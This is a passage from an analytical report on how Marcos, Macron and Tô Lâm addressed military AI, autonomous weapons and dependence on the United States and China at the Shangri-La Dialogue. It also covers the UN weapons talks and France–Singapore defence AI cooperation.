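Marcos did not say which technologies he meant in his seventh point, and he never used the words "artificial intelligence". He described disruption to politics and society rather than to the military balance. His fifth point shows that he also worried that developing countries could be shut out of powerful technologies.

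Near the end of his speech, Marcos said the Philippines was "actively seeking to amplify Indo-Pacific voices" in the global discussion of lethal autonomous weapon systems. It also wanted the region to agree on norms of responsible behaviour in outer space and cyberspace. He linked this diplomacy to his country's campaign for a UN Security Council seat in 2027–28.

The Philippines had already hosted a meeting in Manila in December 2023 on Indo-Pacific views of autonomous weapons, and it had joined a group of mainly Latin American states in submitting a draft treaty text. Marcos's sentence was more cautious. He asked that the region be heard, but he did not call for a ban or say what the region should ask for.

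One reason for caution may be that countries in the region disagree about autonomous weapons. India was one of four states that voted against the UN General Assembly's first resolution on the subject, which passed in December 2023 with 152 votes in favour. Greater Indo-Pacific influence would therefore not necessarily strengthen support for the Philippine position.

Nobody raised the subject in the question session. One delegate suggested that Philippine behaviour was putting ASEAN's long peace at risk, which Marcos denied. Another asked what equipment the armed forces would buy in the coming years. Marcos said only that the defence department was looking for suppliers and that the purchases were a deterrent, without mentioning drones or autonomy.

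Marcos also asked the United States and China to reverse the recent growth in nuclear stockpiles and reduce the risk of nuclear conflict. Kishida had promised to encourage the two countries to hold talks on nuclear arms control. In November 2026, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin announced agreements that covered nuclear risks, according to Scripps News' *Trump, Xi and Putin announce agreements after historic meeting in China* (2026).

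### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

Governments discuss these weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. They decide by consensus, so one country can block a decision. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had wanted negotiations on a binding agreement to begin by the end of 2026.

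The treaty's review conference that November missed his deadline. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed opening negotiations. The Philippines was not a sponsor, and New Zealand was the only one from Asia or Oceania. Governments instead agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing to binding rules, as ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" but admitted that the glass might be half empty.

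Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that a clear majority had supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. In closed sessions on the last night, the supporters dropped the word "protocol" and settled for "an instrument" with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning, the draft still said that governments would "negotiate" and referred to "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and both had been removed by half past three.

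Løvold's newsletter for Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty, blames Russia and the United States equally in its headline, but its details are mostly about Russia. Løvold says that American diplomats helped to weaken the text but does not identify any phrase they refused on the final night. The consensus rule protected both countries in any case, and it will apply again to whatever governments draft by 2028. Løvold concludes that states which want binding rules will have to pursue them outside the convention. They could write a treaty there without Russia's consent, but it would not bind Russia or any other military power that declined to join.

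## What did Macron and Tô Lâm say about artificial intelligence and dependence on the great powers?

Macron wanted Europe and Asia to work together so that neither Washington nor Beijing could dictate to them. On the day of his keynote, his government signed agreements with Singapore to develop AI together, including for military use. Tô Lâm was more worried that governments would get into a war unintentionally, and he named AI among the things that could make this more likely. He asked for human responsibility, better communication and shared norms.

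### Macron's coalitions of action

Macron called the division between the United States and China the biggest risk facing the world, according to The Star's *Macron touts ‘positive new’ Asia-Europe alliance amid US-China rivalry* (2025). He was mainly concerned about the effect on other countries, which would be told to choose a side. If they did, he said, "we will kill the global order", along with the institutions that governments built after 1945 to keep the peace and cooperate on health, climate and human rights, as AAP reported. He also criticized states that claim spheres of influence, which he called "spheres of coercion". His examples ranged from the edge of Europe to the islands of the South China Sea, though he did not name Russia or China at that point.

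Macron's remedy was "coalitions of action". He said the time for non-alignment had "undoubtedly passed", as quoted in Dominguez's *Macron calls for Europe and Asia to unite*. Non-aligned countries stay out of the great powers' blocs. Members of his coalitions would also work together on particular matters, such as trade, defence, supply chains and the environment. He hoped to work with India, Southeast Asia and the 12 members of the CPTPP, a trade agreement that spans the Pacific. He was also open to including the United States and China, although it is unclear what role either would have in a group whose members want to depend on them less.

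Macron used the phrase "strategic autonomy" more than ten times, according to Pajon (2025), a researcher at the French think tank Ifri. He meant being able to say no, which did not require self-sufficiency. Nor did he mean neutrality, since he called France an ally of the United States. "We want to cooperate, but we don't want to depend," he said, and he did not want life in Europe to change "because of the decision of a single person", apparently Donald Trump. For Europe, autonomy meant being able to defend itself, and Europeans would then help Asian countries do the same. Modi had also refused to take sides in 2018, but he had not asked other countries to join together on that basis.

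Pajon found that Macron criticised China more harshly than the United States. Macron compared the war in Ukraine with what China might do to Taiwan or the Philippines, and Singapore's defence minister, Chan Chun Sing, voiced reservations about the comparison the next day. Many Asian governments like autonomy because it keeps them out of the quarrel between the two powers.

### What Macron said about technology

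Press reports of the speech include only general remarks on technology. Macron urged Europe and Asia to work closely on "defence, security and all the building blocks of our value chains", meaning the companies and countries that turn raw materials into finished goods. He wanted coalitions that would "derisk our models", by which he seems to have meant economic models rather than AI models. Neither Dominguez nor The Star quotes him on AI, computing, space or cyber, but both printed only extracts, so he may have discussed these subjects elsewhere in the speech.

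Macron wanted governments to apply existing rules on borders, sovereignty and trade consistently, in Gaza as well as in Ukraine. The reported passages contain no proposal for a new rule on any technology.

Macron's armed forces minister went further the next day. In *Fourth Plenary Session*, Lecornu (2025) told delegates that Macron's "coalitions of the independents" could begin in space, cyber and the seabed, an idea he credited to Macron's speech. He wanted new rules because international law in these areas was either only beginning or ineffective. A few pioneering countries could start, but he thought the effort would mean little unless the United States, China, Russia and India joined. Meanwhile, he said, countries should keep innovating, and he listed AI, post-quantum encryption and underwater robotics among the "capability answers".

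Lecornu's most concrete example was attribution, or working out who is behind a cyberattack. A government that cannot do this depends on someone else's account when it decides how to respond. Lecornu said France would be among the countries able to do it for themselves, and that every country should be. He also predicted that within one to three years a keynote speaker might devote a whole speech to such subjects.

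### The agreements with Singapore

On the day of the keynote, but separately from it, Macron and Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, raised relations to a "comprehensive strategic partnership", Singapore's first with a European country. Dom (2025) reported that Macron called it a "tangible roadmap to innovate together". After meeting Wong, he said of the United States and China that "we don't want to depend on either of them", according to DW, which was blunter about the purpose than the reported parts of the keynote.

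The leaders of France and Singapore witnessed the exchange of 13 agreements. Their countries' joint declaration, published by Singapore's Ministry of Foreign Affairs in *State Visit by President of the French Republic Emmanuel Macron to Singapore* (2025), describes AI as both a risk and an opportunity. The two countries' AI safety institutes are to do joint research and improve the evaluation of advanced AI, and may share work on testing and standards. The governments also promised to cooperate on quantum technologies, space and cyber security.

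The military part is more specific. France and Singapore had set up a joint laboratory for defence AI in April 2023. A new letter of intent brings soldiers and companies into its work, according to Singapore's Ministry of Defence in *Defence Deliverables Signed During President Emmanuel Macron’s State Visit to Singapore* (2025). The partners chose four uses:

- making sense of large amounts of information
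- countering disinformation
- autonomous systems
- checking that AI systems work as intended

They also amended a 2003 arrangement on defence technology to include AI, quantum technology, microelectronics and supply chain resilience. The ministry gave no budget or deadline for any of this, and a letter of intent is a weak promise. But the AI cooperation is more credible because the laboratory already existed.

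There has been some follow-up on quantum computing. The Quantum Insider's *FSQS 2025 Expands France-Singapore Quantum Collaboration* (2025) reported that the French company Quobly signed a research agreement in November 2025 with a Singaporean programme for making quantum devices. The partners plan to develop components for practical quantum computers.

### Could France deliver?

Asian ministers liked the message. Chan welcomed the emphasis on autonomy and sovereignty, and Japan's defence minister, Gen Nakatani, whose country is a close American ally, called strategic autonomy essential. *Asia in focus as US, France make competing offers* (Lai, 2025) described the weekend as a contest for influence between Macron and Hegseth.

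Pajon reported this warm reception but thought the proposal lacked operational clarity. Macron gave few details of France's strategy for the region and did not explain how France would stay engaged there while it was preoccupied with a war in Europe and the United States was withdrawing from European defence. She warned that he might raise hopes that France and Europe could not meet, which would damage their credibility. Milhiet (2025), in *Emmanuel Macron in Singapore for the Shangri-La Dialogue*, similarly called France a secondary power with limited influence over the rivalries that shape the region.

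France does have some forces in the Indo-Pacific. Dominguez put them at 8,000, spread around territories with about 1.65 million French nationals. But a better reply to doubts about France's means is that Macron had not offered to protect anyone. He said France did not want to replace other countries as a security guarantor and would "never sell what we cannot deliver". Jean-Loup Samaan, a researcher interviewed by Anadolu, understood the third way as a mutual arrangement in which Europeans and Southeast Asians each strengthen their own autonomy. On that reading, the third way should be judged by whether partners can buy, build or learn something useful from France. Indonesia ordered 42 French fighter jets in 2022, and Singapore has its AI laboratory. Milhiet would add scale through cooperation between the European Union and ASEAN, which together have more than a billion people.

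This reply is stronger for technology than for defence, because a country can add a French technology supplier without waiting for France to send a fleet. But a second supplier reduces dependence only if its products are good enough and it does not rely on the first. French AI companies rely heavily on American chips, and American companies have the strongest models.

In 2026, a US government directive forced Anthropic, an American AI company, to take its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline because of a possible security issue. According to WGAU, Macron said he had made a forceful plea to the United States not to keep the most advanced AI to itself. He also warned that American companies could lose value if they switched off access. Anthropic has since released newer Fable models to the public. The episode supports Macron's account of dependence, since a decision in Washington took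 away a tool that people elsewhere were using. It also suggests that France had not gained much autonomy in AI a year after his speech, since he still had to ask the United States for access.

### Tô Lâm's three crises

In *Keynote address by General Secretary and President To Lam at Shangri-la Dialogue*, Tô Lâm (2026) described a world "more connected yet more vulnerable" and more technologically sophisticated "yet more exposed to misuse". Technology has a part in each of the three crises that he said were reinforcing one another and converging most visibly in the Asia-Pacific.

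The first was a crisis of the international order. Governments still invoke rules, but the rules bind them less and less. Small and medium-sized states face pressure to choose sides, and stronger states can coerce them through technology as well as trade, finance and military force. The things that connect countries, such as supply chains, cyberspace and undersea cables, may become areas of conflict.

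The second crisis Tô Lâm described concerned development. He said that new technologies create opportunities but also new divides between countries, and that governments increasingly use data and technology to exert pressure. He argued that for many nations development is the foundation of security, so a country that loses access to technology may become less stable as well as poorer.

The third crisis was one of trust. Tô Lâm feared much the same spiral of suspicion that Lee had described in 2019, and he thought that AI, quantum technologies and autonomous systems could make it worse by feeding suspicion and helping people manipulate information. They could also shorten the time for decisions, which would leave governments less chance to notice that they have misread an event before they act.

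Tô Lâm did not name the United States or China. He told "partners with significant influence" that the region wanted "responsible commitment" from them, rather than any major power's mere presence or absence. Macron had named both countries, though he was vague about which he was criticising. Mothership's *Vietnam President To Lam warns of '3 foundational crises'* (2026) reported that Vietnam had moved from "bamboo diplomacy", which stressed national interests and resilience, to a more outward-looking "fenceless diplomacy". Seeking good relations with all countries would give Vietnam an obvious reason not to name either power.

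### What Tô Lâm proposed on AI

One of Tô Lâm's six recommendations was about norms for new technologies and the defence industry, so Lecornu's prediction of a whole keynote on such subjects had partly come true. Tô Lâm listed possible misuses of these technologies, among them cyberattacks, automated conflict and unlawful surveillance. In defence, he said, the critical question was "the extent to which humanity can retain control" over technology, and its power mattered less. He then made five requests:

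1. Governments should talk more about AI in defence and security.
2. People should keep ultimate responsibility for decisions with grave consequences.
3. States need clearer norms of conduct in cyberspace.
4. They should protect undersea cables and critical data infrastructure better.
5. They should be more open about technologies that affect strategic stability.

Tô Lâm's second request is the most important and the least precise. Responsibility is a weaker requirement than control, because a commander can be responsible for a strike even if a machine chose the target and no one checked it. Tô Lâm did not specify which decisions were grave enough to be covered. He also did not call for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons or mention the UN talks on them, in which Marcos had wanted the region to be heard. A state could accept his wording without giving up any autonomous weapons it has.

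He was more specific about communication, calling for early warning, emergency channels, agreed procedures for handling incidents, and "verifiable actions". In a separate recommendation on preventive diplomacy, he called for quicker mediation and regular contacts among armed forces, coastguards, scholars and businesses. These proposals are close to what Albanese meant by guardrails, except that they add mediation.

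But Tô Lâm described kinds of mechanism without proposing a particular one, with members, a host or a date. None of the channels was specifically for AI. That is awkward because his speech called for a move "from merely reiterating principles to operationalizing mechanisms". In his defence, he said new initiatives should not weaken ASEAN, which already runs forums that could take up the work. He also promised to support the Philippines, ASEAN's chair in 2026, but on peace, development and connectivity in general rather than on AI.

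The undersea principles launched at the same Dialogue and the Trump–Xi channel for AI incidents were partly in line with what he wanted, though nothing suggests that the keynote caused either. The AI channel connects only the United States and China, so a Southeast Asian government affected by an incident would have to learn about it from one of them.

Tô Lâm's fifth recommendation, on disinformation, deserves more suspicion. He wanted technology platforms to be more accountable and governments to cooperate against "false and malicious information". Societies need protection from organised deception, but Vietnam's government censors political criticism, and the speech included no test for distinguishing a foreign influence operation from a citizen's complaint. His objection to "unlawful" surveillance has a similar weakness, because each government can make its own surveillance lawful.

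Coverage in Vietnam was favourable. Tuoi Tre News' *Shangri-La Dialogue signals Vietnam's evolving position* (2026) presented the speech as a bid for a larger role in setting the international agenda. VietnamPlus collected praise from abroad, but it belongs to the state news agency, so its selection is weak evidence of how other governments received the proposals.

### Will smaller states pay for autonomy?

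The autonomy Macron argued for is expensive, and better planning in Paris would not change that. A government that wants alternatives may have to pay for a second supplier, train people on both systems and keep some capacity idle for emergencies. It may also annoy the great power whose products it stops buying. Lecornu acknowledged some of the expense. He said the war in Ukraine showed the need for equipment in large quantities, conflicts in the Middle East showed the need for precision and advanced technology, and paying for both was a huge burden on public spending. Tô Lâm noted that growth was slowing while debt and the cost of capital were rising. A government in that position may well prefer to stay dependent because it is cheaper.

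The best answer is that a country can be autonomous without making everything itself. Lecornu said that sovereignty requires a state to run some projects alone, but that it can share others. At the 2026 Dialogue, ASEAN's secretary-general advised countries to deepen their partnerships, including those with major powers, to diversify them, and to invest at home in governance, infrastructure and people (Kao, 2026, *SG Dr. Kao Remarks for the 2nd Plenary Session*). Much of that investment is useful even if no great power ever applies pressure.

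A small state can download an open AI model and run it on its own computers, where no foreign government can switch it off. This costs far less than the billions needed to train a leading model, but some dependence remains, because the best open models are Chinese and the most capable chips are mostly American designs. Singapore can afford to divide its reliance among several partners, and has done so by working with France on defence AI and later joining the American-led Pax Silica. Poorer countries have fewer such choices, and Macron's coalitions would have to offer them money or technology on easy terms to change that.

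### A danger to limit or a capability to secure?

Tô Lâm treated military AI mainly as a danger that states should limit together. He also said AI could help countries develop, govern and foresee risks, and he wanted more cooperation on technology and skills. But he did not urge smaller states to acquire their own AI for security.

Macron's position on AI and dependence on the great powers has to be drawn from his other statements and agreements, because the reported parts of his keynote do not set it out. Masciaga reports in *Macron* that, in New Delhi in February 2026, he described an alternative to American and Chinese dominance of AI that would combine innovation with responsibility. He later agreed a declaration with Japan's prime minister that recognised a need to strengthen national AI capabilities (*Déclaration conjointe franco-japonaise sur la coopération dans le domaine de l’intelligence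 artificielle*, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs). France and Singapore are developing autonomous systems and ways of checking them in the same programme. Macron therefore leaned towards building capability, with safety work alongside it.

The two approaches deal with different problems. If American and Chinese systems leave commanders just minutes to decide, only the two great powers can give them more time, and a better AI laboratory in Singapore or Hanoi will not help. This favours Tô Lâm's approach. But an agreement on human responsibility would not have kept Anthropic's models online when Washington wanted them off. A country needs an alternative it can use to protect itself against that. The approaches can also conflict, since every state that builds its own military AI adds another system that might misread an incident and another government that the emergency channels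 would have to reach.
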